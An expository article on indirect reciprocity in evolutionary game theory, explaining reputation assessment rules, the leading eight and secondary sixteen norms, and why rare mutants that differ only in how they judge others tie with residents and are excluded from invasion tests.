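# Rare-mutant invasion analysis in indirect reciprocity: when mutants that differ only in how they judge others can be ignored

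## Reputation, judging rules and the test for invasion

Indirect reciprocity is a mechanism by which cooperation can evolve among people who may never meet twice. Someone helps a stranger and is later helped by a third person who saw or heard about it. Sigmund (2015), in *Moral assessment and moral hazard in indirect reciprocity*, summarised the idea as "You scratch my back, and someone will scratch yours." Indirect reciprocity belongs to evolutionary game theory, the study of populations in which a behaviour's success depends on what everyone else is doing, and successful behaviours spread through inheritance or imitation.

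The field's standard tool is an invasion test. Nearly everyone in an imagined population behaves in one way, a few deviants appear, and the modeller works out who does better. In indirect reciprocity, a deviant can help different people or judge others' conduct by a different standard. Most stability analyses include only deviants who help differently. Whether modellers can leave out deviants who only judge differently depends on the model.

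### The donation game

Almost all of the theory uses one game, in which two people meet at random. One of them, the donor, can pay a cost c to give the other, the recipient, a benefit b, where b is larger than c. If the donor refuses, neither person's payoff changes.

Suppose that b is 3 and c is 1, and two people each take one turn in each role. If both help, each ends with 2. If both refuse, each ends with 0. If only one of them helps, the helper ends with −1 and the refuser with 3. Refusing leaves a player better off by 1 whatever the partner does, so defection (refusing to help) is the better choice in a single round, even though two helpers do better than two defectors.

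Reputation can reverse this if some donors act on it. In the simplest model in Nowak and Sigmund's *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (1998), players have a good image if they helped on their last turn as donor and a bad image if they refused. "Discriminators" help recipients with a good image and refuse the rest. Among discriminators, a player who helps loses c but is more likely to receive b later. The later donor must know the player's image for this to work, and Nowak and Sigmund found that discriminators can keep defectors out only if the probability q of knowing it exceeds c/b. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, people must know the images of more than a third of those they meet. The game must also last long enough for a good reputation to be rewarded, but with b = 1, c = 0.1 and every image known, an average of about 1.2 rounds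 per generation was enough.

### Whom to help and how to judge

Some neighbours lend each other tools. Karl, who often keeps what he borrows, asks Rosa for her drill, and she refuses. Her refusal follows from her action rule, which specifies whether she helps, given the reputations involved. Ines sees this, and her assessment rule determines whether she now regards Rosa as good or bad. Ines may think Karl deserved the refusal. Tom, another neighbour, may lend his own tools to exactly the same people as Ines does and still think worse of Rosa, because he disapproves of any refusal, no matter who is refused.

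Tom and Ines have the same action rule and different assessment rules. A social norm is the two rules together. If nearly everyone on the street follows Ines's norm, hers is the resident norm and Tom is a mutant, a member of a small minority that deviates from it. More exactly, he is an assessment-only mutant, since nothing sets him apart except his opinions. (Usage varies. Peña, Garcia and Handfield (2026), in *Cooperation thrives when moral judgment matches moral conduct*, call the pair a "moral system" and keep the word "norm" for the assessment rule alone.)

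Researchers sort assessment rules by how much information the observer uses (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*). Under a first-order rule, the observer considers only what the donor did. A second-order rule adds the recipient's reputation, so the observer can tell a justified refusal from an unjustified one. A third-order rule adds the donor's own previous reputation, so the observer can judge the same act differently depending on whether that reputation was good or bad.

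If reputations and actions each take two values, a third-order observer can face eight situations and must judge the donor good or bad in each, which gives 2⁸ = 256 assessment rules. A donor who looks at both reputations faces four situations, so there are 16 action rules and, combined with the assessment rules, 4,096 norms. Ohtsuki and Iwasa identified eight of these norms, the "leading eight", that sustain stable cooperation when everybody shares the same opinions. Peña and colleagues study games in which both players act and let the observer also consider the partner's action, for a total of 1,048,576 combinations.

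Four first- or second-order rules appear throughout the literature. The letters in the last column give the four verdicts from left to right. *When do stereotypes undermine indirect reciprocity?* and other papers use the same shorthand.

| Assessment rule | Helps a good recipient | Helps a bad recipient | Refuses a good recipient | Refuses a bad recipient | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | good | bad | bad | GGBB |
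| Simple standing | good | good | bad | good | GGBG |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good | GBBG |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad | GBBB |

Under these four rules, observers disagree only about conduct towards bad recipients, so the rules would be impossible to tell apart in a population where nobody ever had a bad reputation.

Under image scoring, the only first-order rule in the table, discriminators must refuse to help bad recipients but get a bad image for doing so. Schmid, Shati and colleagues (2021) recount in *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* that image scoring turned out to be unstable for this reason. Simple standing and stern judging both remove the penalty for a justified refusal, but stern judging penalizes helping a bad recipient, while simple standing does not. Shunning is harsher still, because anyone who meets a bad recipient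 gets a bad image whatever they do. Of the four rules, only simple standing and stern judging belong to the leading eight, as Murase and Hilbe (2024) note in *Indirect reciprocity under opinion synchronization*.

### Shared opinions, private opinions and mistakes

Under public assessment, everyone holds the same opinion of any given person. Modellers usually assume that one observer watches each interaction and the whole community adopts that observer's verdict. Under private assessment, each person has their own opinions of who is good and who is bad, and these may differ from other people's. Modellers record the opinions in an "image matrix", with a row for each judge and a column for each person judged. Public assessment is the special case in which all the entries in each column are the same.

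The choice between public and private models matters for mutants like Tom. *Evolutionary stability of cooperation in indirect reciprocity under noisy and private assessment* (2023) points out that public models have often assumed that everybody uses the same assessment rule, because people who judge by different rules could not hold a shared view of someone's reputation. In private models, each person can use a different rule.

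Many models fall between the extremes of public assessment and independent opinions. Murase and Hilbe (2024) measure agreement by the probability that one person thinks well of a third party, given that another person does. That probability is 1 under public assessment and equals the overall share of good opinions when opinions are statistically independent.

People in these models also make mistakes. An assessment error occurs when Ines's rule calls for "good" but she labels Rosa bad. An implementation error occurs when someone fails to carry out an intended action, as when Rosa means to lend the drill but cannot find it. In most models, intended help can fail this way, but an intended refusal never turns into help. A perception error occurs when Ines misreads what she saw, for instance by mistaking a refusal for a loan.

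Under public assessment everyone shares the same mistaken verdict, but under private assessment a mistake causes disagreement, which can grow. A disagreement about a recipient leads to another about the donor who helped that recipient, and so on. Schmid and colleagues simulated 90 players, a third of them following one of the leading-eight norms, a third always helping (ALLC) and a third never helping (ALLD). Observers misperceived 5% of actions, yet the followers of the leading-eight norm regarded one another as bad 11.6% of the time.

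Assessment rules differ in how well they withstand this. Sigmund gives a rough calculation for discriminators whose opinions are nearly independent and whose intended help fails with probability ε. Under simple standing, the share of good opinions settles at 1/(1 + √ε), which is about 88% when ε is 2%. Under stern judging, it settles at one half no matter how small the error rate is, and a stern judge's opinion of a neighbour is then no more informative than a coin toss.

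### The rare-mutant test

*Indirect reciprocity with stochastic rules* (Murase and Hilbe, 2023) describes the usual procedure for a large population under public assessment. As an example, suppose the residents are discriminators who use stern judging, observers accidentally reverse 2% of verdicts, and there are no other errors.

The residents first play among themselves until the share with a good reputation settles at a long-run value, h*. A discriminator helps the good and refuses to help the bad, as stern judging requires, so bad reputations come only from mistaken assessments and h* is 0.98. As long as some assessments are mistaken, the population reaches the same h* from any starting point.

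A vanishingly small share of mutants then enters the population. They are so few that they meet only residents and do not change h*, but they acquire their own reputations, and the share of them with good reputations settles at H*. For example, a mutant who never helps gets a good reputation by refusing a bad recipient and being judged correctly (0.02 × 0.98), or by refusing a good recipient and being judged incorrectly (0.98 × 0.02). H* for these mutants is therefore about 0.04.

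The last step is to compare the two payoffs. With b = 3, c = 1 and one turn in each role, a resident gives help and receives it with probability 0.98 each, for a payoff of 1.96. The ALLD mutant never helps and receives help only 4% of the time, so it earns about 0.12 and cannot invade. ALLC mutants also fail, though narrowly. They always help, and observers judge them bad for helping someone bad, so H* is 0.96 and they earn 1.88. For a general assessment error rate μ, residents beat ALLD when b/c exceeds 1/(1 − 2μ). *Exact conditions for evolutionary stability in indirect reciprocity under noise* (Glynatsi, Hilbe and Murase, 2025) derives the same threshold for stern judging against every alternative action rule, when assessment errors are the only kind.

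Under image scoring, discriminators who refuse bad recipients become bad themselves, and bad reputations spread until h* is only one half. By the same calculation as before, residents earn 1.00 and ALLD mutants earn 0.06, so ALLD fails to invade. ALLC mutants never refuse anyone, so they keep a good image 98% of the time, earn 1.94 and invade easily. Testing only defectors would therefore have made image scoring appear stable.

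### What counts as stable

The biologist Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, gave the idea of an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, its two-part form. Write E(J, I) for the payoff of strategy J against strategy I. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of two conditions holds:

1. E(I, I) > E(J, I), so that a rare J does worse than the residents.
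2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J), so that J does equally well against residents but loses ground once its bearers begin to meet one another.

The second condition deals with ties, which can let a mutant invade. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) gives an example in which two players each earn 2 if both choose S1, and each earn 1 otherwise. In a population of S2 players, a lone S1 mutant earns 1, like everyone else, so selection does not remove it. If a second S1 mutant appears and the two meet, they each earn 2, and S1 can then take over.

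Most work on indirect reciprocity uses a stricter standard, which keeps the first condition and drops the second. Murase and Hilbe in 2023, and Glynatsi and colleagues after them, require every rare mutant to earn strictly less than the residents. Game theorists call a strategy that meets this standard a strict Nash equilibrium. The standard excludes some strategies that Maynard Smith's definition allows. For example, the stable mixture of aggression and retreat in the Hawk–Dove game, a classic model of animal fights, meets only the second condition. A strategy can be stable in either sense without being cooperative. Universal defection is a strict Nash equilibrium in the donation game, because people who never help don't reward a good reputation, so a mutant who helps them loses c and gains nothing.

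A mutant that earns exactly what the residents earn is neutral, so its share of the population changes only by chance. In Nowak and Sigmund's model, unconditional helpers do exactly as well as discriminators once defectors have disappeared, so they can spread by random drift. Once unconditional helpers have replaced enough discriminators, defectors can exploit their help and spread again. The simulations cycled repeatedly between cooperation and collapse, and cooperation lasted much longer when Nowak and Sigmund left out the unconditional helpers.

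Under the strict definition, one neutral mutant is enough to disqualify a norm, so the result can depend on which mutants the modeller includes. In October 2026, Peña and colleagues still tested each of their million-odd combinations only against other action rules, with the assessment rule held fixed. The usual justification is that a rare mutant's opinions cannot change the reputations that the population assigns. But Sigmund had already cautioned that showing that no other action rule can invade one of the leading eight does not rule out invasion by another assessment rule.

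## Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search through 4,096 social norms

By 2003 theorists knew that some ways of judging people support cooperation better than others. Panchanathan and Boyd (2003), in *A tale of two defectors*, found that image scoring cannot sustain indirect reciprocity once people make mistakes, while a standing rule can. Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa, biologists at Kyushu University in Japan, then listed and tested every norm up to a certain level of complexity.

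In a seminar abstract, *ESSs for Indirect Reciprocity* (2003), Ohtsuki reported 136 assessment rules and 16 action rules, or 2,176 combinations, of which nine were important stable ones. (The 256 third-order assessment rules reduce to 136 if two rules count as one whenever swapping the labels "good" and "bad" turns one into the other.) In a second abstract, *Theoretical studies on evolution of punishment* (2005), Ohtsuki used all 4,096 combinations and picked out the best eight. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's journal papers were *How should we define goodness?* (2004) and its sequel, *The leading eight* (2006).

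### One assessment rule at a time

In the model, two people from a very large population meet, decide simultaneously whether to help each other, and then change partners. Assessment is public, and errors in implementation and assessment are rare but always possible.

Ohtsuki and Iwasa gave the whole population one of the 256 assessment rules, made one of the 16 action rules resident, and checked whether any of the other 15 could invade. They repeated this for all 4,096 pairs of assessment and action rules. Because ALLD is stable under every assessment rule, they also required residents to cooperate at a high rate.

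Each norm in this space has 4,095 possible rivals, but the search covered only the 15 that have the same assessment rule and a different action rule. It left out the 255 that differ only in their assessment rule and the 3,825 that differ in both rules.

The attribution of this reason to Ohtsuki and Iwasa's 2004 paper rests on later citations. For example, Murase and Hilbe cite the paper when they leave out mutants with a different assessment rule because "rare mutants have no influence on how the population assigns reputations".

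The argument is easy to check for a model with shared reputations. Suppose Tom, who disapproves of every refusal, lives among stern judges. His verdict on Rosa becomes her public reputation only if he is the observer, and in an infinite population any one person almost never is. When it is his turn to lend a tool, he looks up the borrower's public reputation like everybody else. He therefore helps the same people as his neighbours, has a good reputation as often as they do, and earns the same payoff.

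The same reasoning applies to the 3,825 rivals that differ from the residents in both how they act and how they judge others. Their different judgments have no effect, so each earns exactly as much as one of the 15 rivals that differ only in how they act. Testing those 15 is therefore enough to find every rival that does better than the residents.

However, no norm can be strictly stable against all 4,095 alternatives. Assessment-only mutants such as Tom tie with the residents, and under the strict definition one tie disqualifies a norm. Modellers leave these mutants out of the test, so "evolutionarily stable" in these models means stable against other action rules, given how the community judges.

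### The eight norms

Eight norms met both requirements. They share five of the eight verdicts that a third-order observer must give and three of the four decisions that a donor must make.

| Donor and recipient | What the donor should do | Verdict if the donor helps | Verdict if the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good donor, good recipient | help | good | bad |
| Good donor, bad recipient | refuse | varies | good |
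| Bad donor, good recipient | help | good | bad |
| Bad donor, bad recipient | varies | varies | varies |

Ohtsuki and Iwasa summarised the common part in four principles:

1. Maintenance of cooperation: good people help each other and keep their good names.
2. Identification of defectors: whoever refuses a good recipient becomes bad.
3. Justified punishment: a good donor refuses a bad recipient and stays good.
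4. Apology and forgiveness: a bad donor who helps a good recipient becomes good again.

Each of the three verdicts that vary can be good or bad, which gives 2³ = 8 assessment rules. The second table lists them with Murase and Hilbe's numbering and most of the names they use. The name "standing" for L1 comes from Peña and colleagues.

| Norm | Good donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor helps bad recipient | Bad donor refuses bad recipient | What a bad donor should do with a bad recipient |
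|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (standing) | good | good | bad | help |
| L2 (consistent standing) | bad | good | bad | help |
| L3 (simple standing) | good | good | good | refuse |
| L4 | good | bad | good | refuse |
| L5 | bad | good | good | refuse |
| L6 (stern judging) | bad | bad | good | refuse |
| L7 (staying) | good | bad | bad | refuse |
| L8 (judging) | bad | bad | bad | refuse |

The last column follows from the two before it. When two people with bad reputations meet, the donor should help only if helping restores the donor's good reputation and refusing does not. This is true only under L1 and L2. Peña and colleagues call the resulting action rule the "contrite discriminator" because its followers help anyone while their own reputation is bad.

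L3 to L8 all use the ordinary discriminator rule, so a follower of simple standing in a population of stern judges is an assessment-only mutant, as is a stern judge in a population that uses simple standing. Ohtsuki and Iwasa's procedure established that each of these six norms resists invasion by mutants with other action rules. By design, it did not test which of the six would win in competition with each other.

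An example with b = 3 and c = 1 shows why the eight are stable whenever b exceeds c and errors are very rare. Suppose that a good person refuses to help a good recipient once, which saves 1. On average, the refuser then has one turn as recipient before the next turn as donor, and loses 3 by being refused help. At the next turn as donor, the refuser helps a good recipient, as any resident would have done anyway, and regains a good reputation, ending up 2 worse off overall.

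Murase and Hilbe searched the same space again in 2023, using their own calculation of a rare mutant's payoff, and found sixteen more norms that are both stable and fully cooperative in the limit of rare errors. Under these "secondary sixteen", a bad donor should refuse a good recipient and becomes good by doing so. Because donors can regain a good reputation without helping, a lapse is more tempting. The culprit saves c twice and loses b once, so the sixteen are stable only if b is more than twice c. Murase and Hilbe also showed that, with deterministic rules and a reputation that changes only when its owner acts as donor, no other norm in the space is both stable and fully cooperative at any ratio of b to c.

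### Why image scoring fails

Image scoring is missing from both lists, and the reason shows how much the residents' assessment rule matters. Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak (2015) give a short proof in *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*. Suppose everyone is a discriminator and observers use image scoring. Let v be the future benefit of having a good reputation instead of a bad one. If observers see every interaction, v equals b.

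Helping costs the donor c and earns a good reputation worth v. Under image scoring, this holds for any recipient because observers judge only the act. The donor should therefore help everyone if v is larger than c and no one if v is smaller. Helping the good and refusing the bad is not the best choice in either case, so discriminators cannot be an ESS. With b = 3 and c = 1, helping a bad recipient costs 1 and earns a good reputation worth 3, which is why ALLC invades.

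The remaining case is v = c. Murase and Hilbe show that a community can reach this balance by forgiving refusals at random. If observers approve of every act of help and also approve of a refusal with probability 1 − c/b, the expected benefit of helping equals its cost. With the same numbers, they forgive two refusals in three. Helping then raises the chance of a good name by 1/3, and since a good name is worth 3, the expected gain is 1, the same as the cost of helping. But the donor is then indifferent between all the action rules, so every mutant is neutral and the norm still fails the strict test.

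Simple standing removes this obstacle by excusing justified refusals. A good donor who meets a bad recipient can now refuse and keep a good reputation, and so has no reason to bear the cost c of helping. A donor who meets a good recipient must still help to keep a good reputation. Discriminating is then strictly best, provided that b is large enough to outweigh the cost and the errors. In his 2005 abstract, Ohtsuki had called the ability to tell justified from unjustified refusals critical.

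It also explains why the leading eight can differ in how they judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient. Refusing avoids the payoff loss from helping and already earns the donor a good reputation, so the donor gains nothing by helping, even if observers would approve.

Peña and colleagues found all eight norms stable in every prisoner's dilemma, a class of games that includes the donation game. In some games outside that class, stability depends on how observers judge a good player who cooperates with a bad one. In a stag hunt, each player does best by matching the other's action. Under all of the leading eight, a bad player cooperates with a good one, so a good player who defects against a bad partner gives up the higher payoff from mutual cooperation. Defecting is then worthwhile only if observers condemn cooperation with bad players. Observers approve of it under L1, L3, L4 and L7,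 so ALLC can invade these four norms in stag hunts.

Peña and colleagues call an assessment rule "consistent" with an action rule if, whenever the partner has also followed the action rule, observers approve of exactly those who follow it. Of the eight, only L2 and L6 are consistent. Only L2 is stable in every game they considered, at least when actions never fail and mistaken assessments are vanishingly rare. Contrite discriminators can invade L6 in some snowdrift games, where the best reply to a defector is to cooperate.

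### Later searches

Like Ohtsuki and Iwasa's search, the later work gave everybody the same assessment rule and let action rules compete. In *Indirect reciprocity provides only a narrow margin of efficiency for costly punishment* (2009), Ohtsuki, Iwasa and Nowak gave donors a third option, paying a cost to make the recipient lose something. With three possible acts and two possible reputations for the recipient, there are 64 second-order assessment rules and nine action rules, which make 576 combinations.

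For each combination, they supposed that everyone except one person followed the action rule, and worked out that person's best reply. If the only best reply was that same rule, they counted the combination as stable. The deviant can choose how to act toward good and bad recipients, but not how to judge others.

Under suitable assessment rules, discriminators who refuse to help bad players but don't punish them are stable when b/c > 1/(1 − 2μ), the same condition as under stern judging. Costly punishers can be stable at higher error rates, but their populations often earn less. With b = 2, c = 1, and a punishment that costs 1/2 and inflicts a loss of 2, refusing to help bad players gives the highest stable payoff as long as fewer than 25% of verdicts are wrong. Punishment gives the highest stable payoff only between 25% and about 29%. Above that, the population does best by never helping.

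In some of their simulations, each player kept a private list of reputations instead of sharing one. Individual mistakes could then destroy indirect reciprocity, unless players gossiped enough to make their lists agree again. With enough gossip, the action rules were stable as predicted, but Ohtsuki and Iwasa still tested only alternative action rules and left out mutants that judge others differently. This omission matters more here than in the original search, because players with private lists act on their own opinions, so a mutant that judges differently may also help different people.

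Ohtsuki and colleagues did let two assessment rules compete in another simulation, but only between groups. One group's norm supported refusing to help people with bad reputations, and the other's supported punishing them. People who saw that members of the other group earned more could move there, and they adopted its norm when they arrived. The more efficient norm quickly won. Within each group, everyone always judged by the same rule.

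Masuda made a similar assumption in *Ingroup favoritism and intergroup cooperation under indirect reciprocity based on group reputation* (2012), where donors can judge outsiders by the reputation of their group. The mutant is a single person with a different action rule towards insiders, outsiders or both. Since each group is infinitely large, one person cannot change the group's reputation. Masuda holds the assessment rule fixed when comparing payoffs.

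By 2015 the restriction was part of the definition of a strategy. In *Reputation Effects in Public and Private Interactions*, a strategy "is called an action rule". The paper studies hypocrisy in a model where some interactions are public and always seen, while others are private and seen only with probability q. Reputations are still common knowledge, so this is public assessment in the sense that matters here. A donor can act differently in the two settings, which gives 16 action rules, and Ohtsuki and colleagues tested them under each of 256 assessment rules. "Honest" donors discriminate in both settings, whereas "hypocrites" discriminate in public and never help in private.

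Let s be the overall share of interactions that somebody sees. Honesty can be stable under nine of the assessment rules, if b/c exceeds s/q. A donor who secretly refuses a good recipient saves c but is caught with probability q, and a donor who is caught goes without help for an average of 1/s rounds, until somebody sees them do a good deed. Hypocrisy can be stable under 48 assessment rules, if b/c exceeds s divided by the share of public interactions.

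They checked these conditions by simulation, with b/c = 5 and 3% of verdicts wrong. Mutants started at 1% of the population, with residents making up the rest, and an invasion counted as successful if the mutants' share ended above 1%. When 25% of interactions were public and observers saw 25% of the private ones, s/q was 1.75 and honesty was stable. When 80% were public and observers saw 10% of the private ones, s/q was 8.2 and hypocrisy was stable instead.

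Mutants who make up 1% of a population are not vanishingly rare. If they judged others by their own rule and observers were drawn at random, they would make 1% of the judgments, which is not negligible compared with an error rate of 3%. This problem does not arise in the simulations, because everyone uses the same assessment rule.

In 2026, Wei and colleagues extended the search to groups, using a public goods game in which each of three players can contribute 1 to a common pool. The pool is multiplied by a factor R and divided equally among the players, whether or not they contributed. An observer who knows a player's reputation, the number of good co-players and the player's action can face 12 situations, which gives 4,096 possible assessment rules. Combining these with 64 action rules gives 262,144 norms.

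With R = 2 and all error rates at 2%, 656 cooperative norms were stable. As R fell, contributing became less rewarding and most of these norms became unstable. At R = 1.1, 128 remained stable, the same 128 that had sustained the most cooperation at R = 2. Each has a different assessment rule, and each of these rules supports just one stable cooperative action rule.

Wei and colleagues summarize the pattern shared by the "successful 128" as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute when both co-players are good, and observers condemn them if they don't. If exactly one co-player is bad, a good player withholds the contribution and stays good. This pattern fixes five of the observer's 12 verdicts, and the other seven can go either way, which gives 2⁷ = 128 rules. For four players, it fixes five of 16 verdicts, which gives 2,048 successful assessment rules. The leading eight fit the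 same pattern, with five of eight verdicts fixed. The open verdicts mostly concern situations that rarely arise when nearly everyone is good, such as meeting two bad co-players, so selection barely acts on them.

The invasion test again uses a few mutants who differ from the residents only in their action rule. In a pairwise game, the share of good reputations settles at the same level from any starting point, but in a group game, 12 of the successful 128 can also get stuck in a state where almost everyone is bad. This happened in calculations where observers wrongly assigned bad reputations far more often than good ones (5% against 0.01%). Wei and colleagues tested stability at the level with the most good reputations, so their test covers mutants who arrive while cooperation is intact, but not those who arrive after it collapses.

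## Murase and Hilbe's 2023 calculation of a rare mutant's payoff

The argument for leaving out mutants like Tom has so far been verbal. Murase and Hilbe (2023), in *Indirect reciprocity with stochastic and dual reputation updates*, wrote out the payoff calculation behind it. They kept Ohtsuki and Iwasa's setting of an infinite population, random pairs and shared reputations, but observers may also judge by chance, for example approving of an act 70% of the time, and may revise the recipient's reputation as well as the donor's. The calculation is easiest to follow when only donors get a new reputation.

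### The residents' reputations

Let r(X,Y) be the probability that a donor with reputation X, who meets a recipient with reputation Y, comes away with a good reputation. It depends on what the donor does and on how observers judge it:

r(X,Y) = P(X,Y) × R(X,Y,help) + (1 − P(X,Y)) × R(X,Y,refuse)

P is the probability that the donor helps, allowing for intended help that fails. R is the probability that the verdict is "good", allowing for assessment errors.

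Suppose that a share h of the residents is good. Donor and recipient are then both good with probability h², both bad with probability (1 − h)², and so on. Each encounter replaces the donor's old reputation with a new one, so h changes at the rate

h² × r(G,G) + h(1 − h) × (r(G,B) + r(B,G)) + (1 − h)² × r(B,B) − h

The long-run share h* is the value of h that makes this rate zero. If assessment errors are possible, there is only one such value between 0 and 1. The rate is positive at h = 0, because some donors become good by mistake, and negative at h = 1, because some become bad by mistake. A quadratic that starts above zero and ends below it crosses zero exactly once in between. In the three-player games of Wei and colleagues, the corresponding equation is cubic and can cross zero three times, so some of their populations have a second resting point where almost everyone is bad.

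### The mutants' reputations and payoff

The equation for the mutants is simpler. A rare mutant's partner is always a resident, and the residents have already settled at h*, so the only unknown is the share H of mutants who are good. Write r′ for the same probability as r, but calculated with the mutant's action rule P′. A good mutant who acts as donor stays good with probability

s = h* × r′(G,G) + (1 − h*) × r′(G,B)

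and a bad mutant who acts as donor becomes good with probability

u = h* × r′(B,G) + (1 − h*) × r′(B,B)

In the long run, as many mutants lose a good reputation as gain one, so H(1 − s) = (1 − H)u. Solving for H gives

H* = u / (1 − s + u)

Murase and Hilbe define the mutant's behaviour in equation 10 of the preprint, but the right-hand side has P where it should have P′. The journal version has the same misprint. Taken literally, the equation would make every mutant act like a resident.

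Payoffs depend on three frequencies of help. Let f be how often residents help each other, g how often a mutant helps a resident, and k how often a resident helps a mutant. With one turn in each role, a resident earns (b − c)f and a mutant earns bk − cg. The residents earn strictly more if

b(f − k) > c(f − g)

The left side is the value of the help a mutant misses, and the right side is the cost it saves by helping less.

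For residents who discriminate, f is h* and k is H*. In the earlier example of stern judging, with 2% of verdicts reversed, b = 3 and c = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Player among stern judges | Share with a good reputation | How often it helps | Payoff | Residents earn more if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.96 | |
| Assessment-only mutant | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.96 | never (a tie) |
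| ALLC | 0.9608 | 1 | 1.88 | always |
| ALLD | 0.0392 | 0 | 0.12 | b/c > 1.042 |
| Helps only bad recipients | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.04 | b/c > 1 |

The ALLD threshold of 1.042 is 1/(1 − 2 × 0.02), the value b/c must exceed for stern judging to be stable. ALLC mutants earn less than residents at any ratio of b to c, because they help more and receive less help. Under simple standing they would receive as much help as residents, since observers approve of helping anyone. They would still earn only 1.94, because they also incur c when they help the 2% of recipients who are bad.

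Stern judges ignore the donor's own past, so s and u are equal. Under L8 ("judging"), a bad donor who meets a bad recipient stays bad whatever the donor does. With the same error rate, h* is 0.9796. A good ALLD mutant stays good with probability s = 0.0396, sometimes because it refuses to help a bad recipient and is judged good for doing so. A bad one can become good only through an error, so u = 0.02. H* is therefore 0.0204, about half its value among stern judges.

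Murase and Hilbe assume that everyone plays enough games for these long-run shares to determine the payoffs, so they leave out what a mutant earns while its reputation is still settling.

### Why meetings between mutants drop out

If mutants make up a share ε of the population, a mutant meets another mutant in a share ε of its encounters. A different partner can change what it receives by at most b and what it gives up by at most c, so these meetings alter its average payoff by at most ε(b + c). Mutants also shift reputations, by an amount that shrinks with ε. If residents earn more than mutants by a fixed margin, these two effects cannot close the gap once ε is small enough.

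For ALLC among stern judges, the margin is 0.0776 when the mutants are vanishingly rare. It is 0.0778 when ALLC makes up 1% of the population and the calculation includes every kind of meeting. The unconditional helpers slightly raise everyone's payoff, but the margin barely changes.

This argument needs a margin. When mutants and residents tie, the small terms that it discards are the only ones that could separate them.

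### Why an assessment-only mutant ties with the residents

Tom follows the residents' action rule P but has his own assessment rule, R′. He earns exactly what the residents earn, and the proof has two steps.

First, Tom's verdicts do not change the shared reputations. Suppose people like him make up a share ε of the population, and the observer whose verdict everyone adopts is chosen at random. The community then in effect judges by the mixture (1 − ε)R + εR′, which becomes R as ε goes to zero. The residents therefore stay at h*, and observers judge Tom's own conduct by R as well.

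Second, Tom acts on the shared reputations, not on his own opinions, so r′ equals r in all four situations. Replacing r′ with r and H with h* turns the mutants' equation into the residents' equation, which h* solves by definition. The mutants' equation is linear and has only one solution, so H* = h*.

The frequencies f, g and k are therefore equal, both sides of the inequality are zero, and Tom earns (b − c)f, or 1.96 in the example. He disagrees with the stern judges about 2% of all encounters, but this doesn't affect what he does. He approves of all help and disapproves of every refusal, so by his standard they misjudge everyone who has just dealt with a bad recipient.

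The same proof works if observers also revise recipients' reputations. Tom and the residents then get new reputations both as donors and as recipients, by the same rule and at the same rate.

### Two reasons for leaving these mutants out

Murase and Hilbe justify the first step by saying that mutants are rare, so too few people judge differently for their verdicts to matter. Glynatsi and colleagues instead describe reputation updating as "externally defined and shared at the population level", so individual mutants cannot change it.

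Even a single Tom would deliver about 2% of the verdicts in a village of 50, the same share that the observers in the example get wrong. An external process is more like a credit bureau whose scores do not depend on what any lender thinks of a borrower. Tom's assessment rule then has no effect, and he earns the same payoff as the residents, however many people share his views. But if no member can influence the bureau's rule, competition within the population cannot explain why the bureau judges sternly.

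Neither reason is enough for the second step, which requires Tom to act on the shared reputations. That step fails under private assessment, as in Murase and Hilbe's 2024 model.

Murase and Hilbe call a norm an ESS if a tiny minority that "adopts a different norm" earns less than the residents, and they define a norm to include its assessment rules. Taken literally, this definition would disqualify every norm they study, because of ties like Tom's. Their results hold because they then consider only mutants with a different action rule. Glynatsi and colleagues call it "sufficient" to consider such mutants, which is true only if a tie with the residents does not disqualify a norm.

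Maynard Smith's second condition doesn't break the tie if reputations are external. A resident who meets a mutant that differs only in how it judges others gets the same payoff as another such mutant would against the same partner. Selection therefore neither favours nor removes these mutants, and their share of the population can drift.

Murase, Kim and Baek had stated the restriction in the abstract of *Social norms in indirect reciprocity with ternary reputations* (2022), where they report stability "against behavioural mutants".

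### The leading eight and the secondary sixteen

Murase and Hilbe used their payoff formulas to find every norm that is stable in this sense and fully cooperative when errors are very rare. Three steps narrow the field:

1. Nearly everyone must have the same reputation, which can be called "good". If both reputations stayed common, full cooperation would mean helping everyone, and ALLD could invade.
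2. Good donors must refuse bad recipients. If they helped them, a bad reputation would cost nothing and nobody would have a reason to earn a good one.
3. A bad donor who meets a good recipient must either help or refuse, and each choice leads to its own family of norms.

If bad donors should help, the result is the leading eight, which are stable whenever b exceeds c. If they should refuse, the result is the "secondary sixteen":

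| Donor and recipient | What the donor should do | Verdict if the donor helps | Verdict if the donor refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good donor, good recipient | help | good | bad |
| Good donor, bad recipient | refuse | varies | good |
| Bad donor, good recipient | refuse | varies | good |
| Bad donor, bad recipient | varies | varies | varies |

Each of the four open verdicts can be good or bad, so there are 2⁴ = 16 norms. Murase and Hilbe call the most lenient one "Forgiver". Under Forgiver, only a good donor who refuses to help a good recipient becomes bad, and that person regains a good reputation the next time they are a donor, whatever they do.

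The sixteen are stable only if b exceeds 2c, because bad donors recover without helping. With c = 1, a good donor who refuses to help a good recipient loses 1 overall if b = 3, but gains 0.5 if b = 1.5.

None of the sixteen can be written as a second-order norm, because good and bad donors have to treat a good recipient differently. Murase and Hilbe suggest that the leading eight seem more natural, since costly apologies are common in many cultures. They suggest that human norms may therefore have evolved where b was not much larger than c, though the model provides no evidence about human history.

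Murase and Hilbe checked the derivation numerically with all error rates at 0.001. For each norm, they calculated h* and discarded the norm if residents helped each other less than 98% of the time. For each of the 15 other action rules, they then found H* and recorded the range of b/c in which the residents earned more than the mutant. Mutants who help with some probability need no separate test, because in any given situation, choosing at random between helping and refusing cannot earn more than the better of the two, and earns the same if both are equally good.

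The search confirmed the list of 24. A year earlier, Murase and colleagues had described the leading eight as the only cooperative and stable norms with two reputations, but this is true only when b is less than twice c.

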